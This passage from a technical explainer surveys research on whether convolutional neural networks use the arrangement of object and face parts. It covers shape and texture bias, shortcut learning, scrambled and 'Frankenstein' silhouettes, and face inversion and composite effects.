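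Kim and colleagues stored the numbers inside ResNets at lower and lower precision, down to 2 bits. The networks became less accurate, and their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. Doshi and colleagues changed only the images, removing the conflicting texture from the background so that it filled only the object's outline. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 models, by about as much as training on stylised images raises it.

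The cue-conflict images are also difficult. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose from all 1,000 labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so the ratio between the two is based on a minority of the answers.

A more basic problem for rearranged faces is that a network can respond to shape without registering how the parts are arranged. Every cat in these images has its ears and legs in the right places, so a network could show a high shape bias by following short stretches of outline, such as the point of an ear, without relating one part to another. Doshi and colleagues found signs of this in a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. Its decisions still depended on small patches, and such training brought little or no gain on their own test of arrangement.

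### Why the easier feature wins

The argument about leftover errors explains why a network may stop at the first sufficient feature, but not why that feature is local. One explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler when a boundary using that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces to separate the categories.

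In the best-known experiment by Shah and colleagues, each image has a handwritten digit above a small photograph. In one class the digit is always 0 and the photograph always shows a car, while in the other the digit is always 1 and the photograph always shows a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label perfectly. When they replaced the digits with random ones after training, the networks did no better than guessing, but replacing the photographs with random ones made essentially no difference. The networks had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks, and neither combining several networks nor training them on adversarial examples changed this.

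Telling a 0 from a 1 is one of the easiest visual tasks, so the experiment shows how extreme the effect can get rather than how extreme it usually is. The effect can also be avoided. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method of selecting features that gets networks to use the photograph.

Another explanation is that networks learn shortcuts, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. To explain which features become shortcuts, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

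One experiment used images of a circle and a square in random positions, with the colour of each shape as a clue to the label. When both clues were right 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network favoured the circle's colour even if it was the less reliable clue. With photographs of birds, the network also relied on the background more than its reliability justified. Making the background smaller or removing its colour helped the network classify more birds correctly.

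Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off mathematically for a simplified two-layer network. With ReLU units, the network relies more on whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is a number that grows with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the network relies more on the second once it is more than about 1.24 times as available as the first. A network without ReLUs or another nonlinear step does not favour more available features in this way. The derivation uses several approximations and does not cover CNNs, but it agrees with the experiments.

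None of these experiments tested parts against their arrangement, but arrangement looks like the less available feature. Fur covers much of a cat, whereas the relation between its eyes and its nose occurs once. A network also has to detect the parts before it can relate them, so computing the relation takes at least one more nonlinear step. Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment with coloured blocks fits this pattern, since their network with ordinary padding mostly learned how high the blocks were in the image rather than their order.

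The same reasoning suggests that what a network learns about faces should depend on the task it is trained for. Eyes alone are enough to tell a face from a chair or a car. Detecting that eyes are present is less useful for telling one person from another, because everybody has them.

### The challenge to texture bias

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the standard claim that CNNs are biased towards texture. They object that the texture in a cue-conflict image brings colours and pieces of outline with it, and that it also fills the background, which favours a network that averages over positions. They add that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape.

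Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and tested 20 people on the same images. They weakened shape by shuffling tiles on a three-by-three or six-by-six grid, and texture by applying a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the original photographs. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent CNN. ViT is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and lets information pass directly between any two of them. CLIP is a training method that matches images with captions.

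| Viewer | 3 × 3 tiles | 6 × 6 tiles | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| ViT trained with CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

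Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. The basic ResNet-50 lost only a fifth of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture, but nearly three quarters when they cut the images into 36 tiles and shuffled them.

This conclusion does little to rescue the idea that CNNs use arrangement. On a 224-pixel image, the tiles are about 75 pixels wide in the coarser grid and 37 in the finer one. With the large tiles, most parts stay whole while their arrangement is lost, and the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. The collapse came with small tiles, which damage the parts themselves. People hardly noticed the coarse shuffle either, so recognising these particular objects must require little large-scale arrangement. (The photographs were mostly ones that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence, which probably makes them easy.)

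Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, raise a different objection, that shuffling might hurt more than smoothing simply because it destroys more information of every kind. To compare the two on a common scale, they used a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements to compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. They define the damage from an alteration as 1 − J(altered)/J(original), so an alteration that reduces J from 4 to 1 scores 0.75. They also replaced shuffling with a smooth warp, which leaves no seams. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which again indicates that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

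But the blur Jiang and colleagues used also softens outlines. By one of their measures, it left only 57% of the edge structure intact, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may come from blurred fine contours. And a smooth warp bends a face without swapping its mouth and eye. The dispute is about which local features matter most, and a network could fit either side's account without relating distant parts.

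Kim and colleagues instead show shape and texture in separate images and record how high the correct label ranks among all the labels. By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 favours neither shape nor texture, with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. They chose half their categories for distinctive shapes and half for distinctive textures, so the even result partly reflects that choice.

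### How current models differ

The 2018 and 2019 figures are for CNNs with the basic ImageNet training of the time. Burgert and colleagues found that a modern training recipe raised what the same ResNet-50 retained under the fine shuffle from 27.6% to 61.8%. Some of this gain may occur because modern training includes images with pieces blanked out, which resemble shuffled ones. But newer small CNNs such as MobileNetV3 still retained only 22%.

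Models that learn from captions are the closest to people in the table. Kim and colleagues also found a preference for shape in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. These are vision transformers trained on far larger collections than ImageNet, so the results do not isolate the effect of any one of these differences. Language does seem to contribute, since *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding it to ordinary supervised training shifted image networks from texture towards shape on a small cue-conflict set.

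In models that answer questions about images, the wording of the question can change the preference even after training. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that asking such models to name either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images changed their shape bias without significantly changing their accuracy. Asking for texture changed it more than asking for shape, because the models already gave mostly the same answers to a neutral question as to one about shape.

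## What CNNs do with rearranged objects

Silhouettes avoid some of the problems with shuffled tiles. A black shape on a white background has no surface texture or scenery, and an experimenter can cut it up and rejoin the pieces while keeping most of the outline.

These tests only work if networks can recognise silhouettes. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that they sometimes can. Blacking in a standard set of coloured drawings reduced accuracy from 80–90% to about 40%, which is still far above guessing. The paper concludes that CNNs become sensitive to shape through training on ordinary photographs. But a network could also recognise a silhouette from short stretches of its outline, without relating them to one another.

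### Six scrambled silhouettes

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these possibilities by testing AlexNet and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet, on 40 silhouettes, half animals and half manmade objects. VGG-19 had the correct label among its top five for 20 silhouettes, and AlexNet for 15. VGG-19's mistakes suggested that it relied on short stretches of outline. For example, it labelled a bear drawn with straight edges as "warplane" or "stretcher", and an electric guitar as "shovel" or "hatchet".

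They then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly by the top-five measure: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version they moved the parts around but kept most of the local edges. In another they kept the overall shape but made its edge serrated. A separate group of ten students saw each version, mixed in with 24 intact silhouettes of other objects, and wrote down what each object was.

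| Silhouettes | VGG-19, correct label in top five | People, one second | People, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| Edges serrated | 0 of 6 | 91.7% | 96.7% |

The students who saw the rearranged versions named about 95% of the intact silhouettes. VGG-19 missed only the shirt among the rearranged versions, and its top five guesses still included "sweatshirt".

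The contrast is striking, but it comes from only six images, and the top-five measure doesn't capture the full effect. On average, VGG-19 gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability when the silhouettes were intact as when they were rearranged. Something about the rearrangement did affect the network, although Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the scrambling also disturbed some local features.

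The students and the network also had different tasks. VGG-19 had to pick a category name, while the students could write anything, and one reported seeing pieces of a broken guitar. Given unlimited time, 80% of the students identified the violin. Baker and colleagues add that every student said the scrambled objects were not real examples of their categories, an answer VGG-19 could not give.

The serrated silhouettes show how heavily VGG-19 depends on fine edges, but they are weak evidence about arrangement. Suppose a unit responds to a hammer's head at the end of its handle. If the serrations stop earlier filters from detecting the head and the handle, that unit won't respond either, even if it represents their relation well. Baker and colleagues' photographs of glass figurines are weak evidence about arrangement for the same reason. VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for 2 of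 the 20 photographs, and AlexNet for none.

### Animals with one half reversed

Baker and Elder (2022) ran a cleaner test in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped one half left to right and rejoined the halves. In the resulting "Frankensteins", an animal's head may sit above its hind legs, but almost all the local outline is unchanged. For comparison, they moved the two halves apart without flipping either, which exposes the straight edges of the cut. They showed people and networks all these versions both upright and upside down.

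*Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (2023), a review that also includes an experiment, describes the results. Separating the halves made both people and networks less accurate. Flipping one half to make a "Frankenstein" made people less accurate, but the networks did as well on Frankensteins as on intact animals. Turning the silhouettes upside down reduced accuracy for both, but people's accuracy fell less for Frankensteins than for intact animals. The networks showed no such difference. The pattern in people would be expected if inversion partly disrupts their use of the overall arrangement, since a Frankenstein has already lost that arrangement.

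CORnet, a recurrent network modelled on the brain that feeds some of its responses back through the same layers, showed the same pattern. So did a ResNet trained on stylised images to rely more on shape and several vision transformers, although all of these might have been expected to do better. *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (AZoLifeSciences, 2022) reports that none of the networks could accurately predict which individual images people would get right or wrong. In it, Elder speculates that networks would need training on a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

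One criticism is that flipping does little to a symmetrical shape. An animal that faces the viewer looks almost the same after a flip, and so does the lower half of many four-legged animals in profile, with one pair of legs at each end. If a network does equally well on such an image and its original, the result doesn't show whether the network uses the arrangement of parts. The criticism cannot explain the whole result, because people did worse on the same images. But a set with many barely altered shapes would make any drop in the networks' accuracy harder to detect. Doshi and colleagues avoid the problem by using pairs of images that show different objects made from identical patches.

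A flip also preserves every relation within each half. The ear is still in the right place relative to the snout, so a network that uses that relation could score just as well. The Frankensteins therefore test only relations that cross the cut, much as misaligned halves do for faces.

*Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, a follow-up study, altered the outline more gradually. An outline can be described as a sum of waves, from broad bends to fine wiggles. The amplitude of a wave is the size of its wiggles, and its phase is their position along the outline. The researchers either removed the fine waves, leaving a smooth shape, or kept their amplitudes and randomised their phases, which puts realistic amounts of detail in the wrong places. People did slightly worse with the misplaced detail than with none, while a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers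 did significantly better with it.

Part of this gain came from the networks' trouble with unnaturally smooth shapes, since misplaced detail helped even when its amplitudes carried no information about the animal. But the transformers did even better with the animal's real amplitudes, so they evidently used how jagged or wavy the outline was, regardless of where the jagged parts were.

### The human brain also has texture-like representations

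Human visual cortex, like CNNs, may represent objects as loose parts, even though people can tell when those parts are rearranged. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, showed people a picture of a real object among synthetic images with similar complex features in scrambled positions. People easily picked out the real object. Models built from brain scans of the same kind of task could not, even with responses from regions of visual cortex selective for categories such as faces or places, and neither could CNNs trained on ImageNet.

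The same brain responses could predict how well people sorted images into categories, so noise in the scans does not seem to be the reason. When Jagadeesh and Gardner weighted the responses differently for each image, the result was more sensitive to natural arrangement, so the responses did contain information about arrangement, but it was not prominent. On this account, people and CNNs share a texture-like representation, and people differ from CNNs in what the rest of the brain does with it.

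Timing may be part of the answer. Samet (2025), in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*, recorded electrical activity from people's scalps while they looked at silhouettes with altered local shape or altered arrangement. A brief response over the back of the head was sensitive to local shape, and a more sustained one over the right temporal cortex was sensitive to arrangement. It is tempting to compare the brief response to a single pass through a CNN and the sustained one to recurrent processing. But CORnet has recurrent connections and still did as well on Frankensteins as on intact animals, so recurrence alone is not enough. (The two brain studies also fit together awkwardly, as some of the category-selective regions are themselves in the temporal lobe.)

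### Are silhouettes a fair test?

*Shape-selective processing in deep networks* points out that a network trained on photographs might use both local and global shape to classify them, but that only the local features might carry over to black shapes. Baker and colleagues' own results show how much unfamiliarity matters, because accuracy fell when they changed how their silhouettes looked without changing the global shape. Of the 40 black silhouettes, 20 were classified correctly. That number fell to 9 when the silhouettes were red, 7 when they were white on a black background, and 3 when only the outlines were kept.

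A 2020 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which the review also describes, made the training and test images more alike. They retrained ImageNet networks to tell circles from squares, then tested them on circles made of small corners and squares made of small half-circles. The networks called the circles squares and the squares circles. But when the training shapes were themselves made of varied elements, such as crosses and tildes, the networks classified the test figures by their overall shape.

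Baker and colleagues found a more local explanation for this apparent use of global shape. A square's sides are straight, while a circle's edge curves steadily, and a network can detect the difference from a piece of the figure. Consistent with this, the networks treated broken-up circles and squares much like whole ones. When the figures were made of short lines pointing in random directions, the networks performed roughly at chance.

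All of these tests measure only the label a network outputs, but a network could represent arrangement in its middle layers and lose it before the output. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* therefore compared how networks' internal layers responded to photographs and to silhouettes with degraded local or global shape. Plain feed-forward CNNs showed no integration of global shape. Networks with recurrent connections, and ResNets, whose residual connections add a layer's input to its output, showed weak selectivity for global shape in their intermediate layers but lost it in later layers. VGG-19 and AlexNet are both plain feed-forward CNNs, so Baker and colleagues' 2018 results may describe the networks least able to use arrangement.

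Silhouettes are also of limited use for studying faces. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* notes that a silhouette is an outline, whereas the configuration of a face is the placement of features inside it. The closest equivalent in an object might be the positions of the windows in a house, which hardly matter for recognizing it as a house.

### Training networks on relations

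If networks ignore arrangement only because using it doesn't improve their accuracy on ImageNet, then training them on tasks where it does should help. To test this, Baker and colleagues took an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on three relations, using simple drawings (*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, 2023).

In the first task, a network had to decide whether two blobs had the same shape, regardless of their sizes and positions. In the second, it had to decide whether a red dot was inside the only closed outline in a picture full of broken ones. In the third, it had to decide whether a polygon containing a red dot had more sides than a second polygon. Each polygon had three to five sides.

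The researchers tested the trained networks on held-out images of the same kind as the training images, then on new kinds of image that followed the same rule. The new images showed unfamiliar blobs or rectangles in the first task, differently shaped or larger outlines in the second, and polygons with six, eight or ten sides in the third. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every test.

| Relation | Network | Same kind of image | New kinds of image |
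|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different shape | AlexNet | 82.2% | 50–58% |
| Same or different shape | ResNet-50 | 56.0% | 45–50% |
| Dot inside or outside | AlexNet | 74.0% | 57–65% |
| Dot inside or outside | ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 60–77% |
| More or fewer sides | AlexNet | 99.7% | 50% |
| More or fewer sides | ResNet-50 | 100% | 50% |

These figures come from networks in which every layer was retrained. When the researchers retrained only AlexNet's last layer, its accuracy stayed near chance on the first two tasks (54.4% and 51.0%) but reached 84.4% on the polygons. The features AlexNet had learned from ImageNet were apparently useful for the polygons but of very little use for the other relations.

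People learned the rules from 150 examples without being told the rules. Their accuracy on new kinds of image did not differ significantly from their accuracy at the end of training. The groups were small, with six people in each of the first two tasks and twelve in the third. A few people struggled with the polygons, and one of them, like the networks, did well in training but generalised little.

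The polygon result shows how a network can get a perfect score without learning the relation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the networks used the angles at the corners. A regular polygon with n sides has corners of

180° × (n − 2) / n

which gives 60° for a triangle, 90° for a square and 108° for a pentagon. During training, a dot near a 108° corner always meant "more" and a dot near a 60° corner always meant "fewer". Squares need an extra rule that takes the other polygon into account. In the new images, the corners measured 120°, 135° or 144°, all wider than a pentagon's. A network that treated any wide corner near the dot as a sign of "more" would give that answer every time. The fully retrained AlexNet did exactly this, labelling all 50 "more" images correctly and all 50 "fewer" images wrongly.

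So these networks did not learn rules that hold for every shape, but recognising a rearranged face does not require such a rule. Baker and colleagues distinguish abstract relations, such as "the same as", which can apply to things of any kind, from concrete relations between particular local patterns. They accept that CNNs can learn a vast range of concrete relations. "An eye above a mouth" is one of these, and the small filter worked out earlier for the toy face detects it. Failing to generalise from pentagons to decagons is a limitation, but it is not evidence that a CNN cannot learn where a mouth belongs.

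### Scrambling features instead of pictures

Farahat and colleagues come closer to testing concrete relations, because they trained a second CNN on the intact or scrambled feature maps of a first one. In 2018, Baker and colleagues had rearranged the pictures shown to a trained network. Farahat and colleagues rearranged responses inside the network, both during and after training, to see how much the natural arrangement could help.

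It helped most on the line drawings, a set of 75,471 human-made sketches in 125 categories. The extra layers alone might have improved accuracy, so Farahat and colleagues also tried a second CNN with only 1×1 filters, which cannot combine information from different positions. That version improved accuracy only slightly.

The comparison between training on intact and on scrambled maps probably understates how much information scrambling can remove, because the same fixed permutation was used for every image. A network could in principle learn the new positions. But an object sits in a different place in each picture, so the permutation changes the spacing between the same two parts from one picture to the next, and small filters cannot easily learn a stable relation between them.

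Farahat and colleagues also trained the second CNN on intact maps and randomly scrambled them only at test time. Accuracy fell sharply on sketches, less on ImageNet and least on a set of animal photographs. The drop was much smaller when they exchanged responses only between neighbouring positions. The networks were therefore relying on the larger-scale arrangement, and disturbing the feature maps did not by itself explain the drop.

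Farahat and colleagues compared ImageNet categories by dividing each category's F1 score after scrambling by its score before. F1 combines the share of a category's images that the network identifies with how often the network is right when it names that category. For a first network with receptive fields 11 pixels wide, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebras, which have distinctive textures, lost the least. Water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts lost the most. For the animal photographs, the ratio ranged only from 0.61 to 0.96.

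These networks still use only fairly local arrangement. On sketches, widening the first network's receptive fields beyond 47 pixels brought little further gain. A square of that size covers about 4.4% of the 224-pixel image. In a face that nearly fills the image, it could hold an eye and its eyebrow but not an eye and the mouth.

Farahat and colleagues also cropped each image repeatedly, keeping 75% of its width and height each time, until the network no longer recognised any of the crops. Networks with larger receptive fields could recognise smaller crops. For a zebra, the face or a patch of stripes was enough. Adding the second CNN also reduced the crop size needed, but only if that CNN had been trained on intact maps. The networks seem to use arrangement to detect one distinctive region better, rather than to check how the whole animal is arranged. That would also explain why a Frankenstein,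 with each half intact, affected them so little.

More training data and different tasks may extend this range. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested models on objects broken into fragments, which a viewer must join into an outline. Larger models and those trained on more data did better, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, came close to human performance. Training models to join fragments gave them a stronger shape bias than training them on shape. However, joining neighbouring fragments is easier than relating an eye to a mouth, and shape bias does not measure sensitivity to how parts are arranged.

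The results with sketches show that CNNs can learn how parts are arranged. Networks trained in the standard way to name photographs make weak use of arrangement, mostly over short distances, and they use it more when the parts alone are not enough to determine the label. In 2018, Baker and colleagues suspected that CNNs would be unable to classify by global shape alone, even with training designed to teach it. No experiment described here refutes that for the whole outline of an object.

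## What networks do with rearranged faces

Researchers could easily test the prediction behind the tutorial picture of a face with an eye, the nose and an ear out of place by swapping the features, running the network and reading the label, but few have published such a test. Most experiments on networks and faces use other manipulations from psychology, such as rotating the features in place or inverting the whole picture. Most also compare embeddings or the responses of inner layers, so they do not show what label the network would give.

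### Eyes and mouth exchanged

The experiment closest to the tutorial picture comes from a bachelor thesis at Radboud University. Diehl (2020), in *Cognitive Psychology For Black Box Models*, trained four small networks to sort greyscale images, 28 pixels wide, into faces, cars and a third class of cats and dogs. One was a plain CNN, one had only fully connected layers, and two were capsule networks, an alternative to CNNs intended to record the pose of each part as well as its presence.

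Diehl then swapped the eyes and mouth in 10 faces, keeping the eyes the same distance apart, and used a program to cut up and rearrange 5,000 faces. The table shows the share of these images that each network labelled as faces, along with the results for inverted faces and photographic negatives. Random guessing would label 33% of images as faces.

| Network | Intact | Eyes and mouth exchanged | Cut up and rearranged | Inverted | Negative |
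|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99% | 60% | 13% | 24% | 4% |
| Fully connected | 90% | 40% | 18% | 19% | 0% |
| Capsules, dynamic routing | 99% | 80% | 20% | 31% | 1% |
| Capsules, EM routing | 97% | 40% | 15% | 29% | 5% |

The CNN labelled six of the ten exchanged faces as faces. If the tutorials were right, it would have labelled all ten that way. But with so few images, six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

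The last column is a warning too. A photographic negative has every feature in its proper place, and the CNN still labelled only 4% of the negatives as faces. Almost any unfamiliar change seems to upset these networks, so the four exchanged faces that it rejected may owe as much to odd-looking edges as to the layout. Diehl concludes that the networks use both features and their composition. That may well be right, but this experiment can't establish it. (The scoring is also the reverse of what the tutorials would want. Diehl counts "face" as the correct answer for a rearranged face, so a network that accepted every jumble would come top.)

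Other researchers have swapped features between people while leaving them in their usual places. *What makes you, you?* (2022) replaced a face's eyes and eyebrows with another person's, and a recognition network's accuracy dropped sharply. In a handful of cases, the network identified the face as the person the eyes came from. Replacing the nose made hardly any difference. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, blanked out features instead. Their face-trained ResNet-101 was right on 86.5% of intact faces. Hiding the eyebrows lowered its accuracy by 43 percentage points, the eyes by 30, the mouth by 20 and the nose by about 15.

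Face-trained networks therefore depend heavily on particular features. Zhang and colleagues also report a synergy among features, which they take as evidence of holistic processing. However, neither experiment moves a feature.

### Features moved slightly

There is better evidence on the small displacements Hinton's objection was about, and it goes against him, at least for networks trained to recognise people. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* used frontal photographs of 48 women. In some copies the researchers moved the eyes closer together or further apart, or the mouth up or down, until they judged the change just noticeable. In others they replaced the eyes or mouth with another woman's.

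They then measured the difference between opposite versions of the same face, such as one with close-set eyes and one with wide-set eyes, as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In two face-trained CNNs of very different design, changing the spacing of features altered the embedding more than changing the features themselves, especially for the mouth. The same pairs tended to differ most in both networks, with a correlation of 0.92.

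The researchers applied the same measure to the raw pixels to check whether the spacing changes were simply bigger. The spacing pairs did differ slightly more in the pixels. But between the pixels and the embedding, the difference grew for the spacing pairs and stayed about the same for the feature pairs, so the networks had amplified the spacing changes. The researchers suggest that this happens because spacing helps to tell similar faces apart. However, they did not run an object-trained network on the same pictures, so the experiment does not show that training on identity is responsible. The experiment also left the basic layout of the face unchanged, with the eyes still above the mouth.

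Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, used computer-generated faces whose shape and surface texture gave conflicting cues to similarity. With frontal views, people judged similarity by shape on 70.1% of trials, and a face-trained CNN did so on 60.4%. Many object-trained CNNs, by contrast, favor texture when shown cats with elephant skin. But the shape of a face includes both the shapes of its features and the distances between them, so a preference for shape could come from either.

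### Eyes and mouth turned in place

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, expressed the Thatcher illusion as a number that they could compute for any layer of a network:

Thatcher index = (d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

d_upright is the distance between the layer's responses to a normal face and to its Thatcher version when both are upright, and d_inverted is the same distance when both are upside down. If the distances are 3 and 1, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. For people the index is positive, because the altered face stands out more when upright. For raw pixels it is 0, because rotating both pictures does not change how much they differ.

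Comparing upright and inverted pairs addresses the worry that a network might react to the Thatcher face only because its eye filters don't respond to upside-down eyes. Suppose a layer just counts upright features, out of two eyes, a mouth, a nose and the outline of the head. The normal upright face scores 5 and its Thatcher version scores 2. Upside down, the normal face scores 0 and the Thatcher version scores 3, because its eyes and mouth are the right way up. The distance between the normal and Thatcher faces is 3 in both orientations, so the index is 0.

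A positive index still does not prove that the network responds to where the features are. If the next layer passes on only the part of the count above 3, the four scores become 2, 0, 0 and 0. The distances are then 2 and 0, and the index is 1. Yet this toy network responds to how many features are upright together, regardless of their positions.

Jacob and colleagues computed the index with 20 pairs of faces for three VGG-16 networks. The network with random weights showed no effect. In the network trained on ImageNet objects, the index was positive in the later convolutional layers and the first fully connected layers, then slightly negative in the last two. In VGG-Face, which was trained to recognise people, the index rose steadily through the network and stayed high to the end. Since the three networks share a design, the difference comes from training. The object-trained network evidently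 computes something relevant and then discards it, much as some networks in the silhouette experiments lost their weak selectivity for global shape before the output.

### Halves joined and slid apart

*Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns* (Akbari and Dobs, 2025) tested three more VGG-16 networks for the composite face effect. One was trained on 423 object categories from ImageNet, one was trained to tell 1,714 people apart, and one was untrained.

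The measure compares two faces that have the same top half but different bottom halves. If a layer codes the top half independently of the bottom, aligning the halves should make little difference to how similar the two faces are. If the bottom half alters the coding of the top, aligning the halves should make the faces less similar. The composite effect is this drop in similarity, so cosine similarities of 0.9 for a misaligned pair and 0.8 for an aligned one would give an effect of 0.1.

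For faces, only the face-trained network showed a composite effect. The effect was strongest in the later layers, and turning the pictures upside down disrupted it. An inverted pair has the same pixels and the same sideways shift as an upright one, so an effect caused by the amount of overlap between the pictures would have remained after inversion.

The object-trained network did respond to alignment in abstract line patterns, showing a composite effect for them as the face-trained network did. This effect appeared earlier in the networks than the one for faces, and it did not depend on the patterns' orientation. The 29 people in the study showed effects of similar size for faces and patterns. An object-trained CNN can apparently combine lines across a join, which fits the finding that such networks use arrangement over short distances. It lacks the later, orientation-dependent step that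 comes with learning to recognise people.

### Faces upside down

Inversion is a less direct test of arrangement than the others, but it is the one that researchers have run on the most networks.

In *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared object-trained and face-trained versions of AlexNet and VGG-16. They retrained only the last layer of each network to identify 30 people and 30 individual cups from upright photographs. Inverting the photographs then reduced accuracy much more for people than for cups in both face-trained networks, but there was no significant difference in either object-trained network. Again, the effect depended on the training rather than the design.

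VGG-Face classified 83% of the inverted faces as cups, while the object-trained AlexNet classified 99.7% of them as faces. The networks' inner layers differed in the same way. In the first fully connected layer of VGG-Face, responses to inverted faces correlated at 0.66 with responses to cups and at −0.04 with responses to upright faces. In AlexNet, responses to upright and inverted faces correlated at 0.86.

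This result matters for the popular claim because a face-trained network can fail to treat a picture as a face even when all the features are present and correctly spaced. The object-trained network is more tolerant. Still, the upside-down features, rather than their positions, may cause this failure.

Exposure to faces alone does not seem to produce the inversion effect. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found the effect in CNNs trained to recognise individual people but not in CNNs trained on objects. Training the object networks to detect faces as well, with the same amount of face experience, did not produce it either. We would expect this if networks can detect faces from the eyes alone.

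The inversion effect doesn't require faces either. When Dobs and colleagues trained a CNN to tell cars apart, it did worse on inverted cars, and CNNs trained on inverted faces did worse on upright ones. An inversion effect in a network is therefore a sign of fine discrimination learned in one orientation, and is not specific to face perception.

In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) measured how the gap in performance between upright and inverted faces grows with training. They trained 1,224 VGG-16 networks on 2 to 1,000 people, with 1 to 300 photographs of each, and tested them on matching new faces. More training steadily improved performance on upright faces, but performance on inverted faces levelled off early and stayed low. The gap widens because the networks get better at upright faces, which is also roughly how it develops in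 children.

One set of results does not fit well with the rest. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, retrained only the last layer of five object-trained CNNs to separate faces from objects. Inverting the faces then lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, while inverting the objects left it unchanged in one network and raised it slightly in the other four. The disagreement may arise because these networks only had to detect faces, whereas Tian and colleagues' networks had to identify individuals. The effect is small, but it suggests that features learned from objects carry some information about a face's orientation, and that a new final layer can use it.

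### How large templates produce holistic effects

In *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing*, Tan and Poggio (2016) proposed that holistic effects appear when each unit responds to a pattern large enough to span several features. On their account, no unit has to represent a whole face.

They demonstrated this with HMAX, a model of the visual system that resembles a CNN but learns much less. Its first layers detect edges in four orientations and take the maximum response over small regions. The next layer compares the result with 1,000 templates copied from parts of 50 training faces. Storing these templates is the only learning the model does. The final layer keeps only each template's best match anywhere in the image and at any size, so it discards position just as global max pooling does.

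Tan and Poggio then varied only the size of the templates. A whole face covered a grid of 17 by 22 units. Large templates covered 12 by 12 units, or 39% of the face, and small ones covered 4 by 4, or about 4%, roughly the size of an eye or a nose.

A template's response falls off as the image departs from the stored pattern. If d is the distance between the two, the standard form of the function they used is

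response = exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/3

Some invented distances show how this can lead to a composite effect. Two composite faces with the same top half but different bottom halves can lie at different distances from a large template that extends across the join. At distances of 0.2 and 0.4, the responses are 0.84 and 0.49, a big difference for identical top halves. When the bottom halves are moved sideways, neither face fits the template well. At distances of 0.8 and 0.9, the responses are 0.06 and 0.03, so the difference nearly disappears. A small template that lies entirely within the top half responds equally to both faces, whether or not the halves are aligned.

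In the simulations, even a single large template could produce the composite effect, but 1,000 small templates could not, although together they covered the face about 43 times over. Processing every part of a face is evidently not enough to produce this effect if no single unit spans several parts. The inversion effect also shrank as the templates went from large to medium to small, and the part-whole effect was smaller with small templates.

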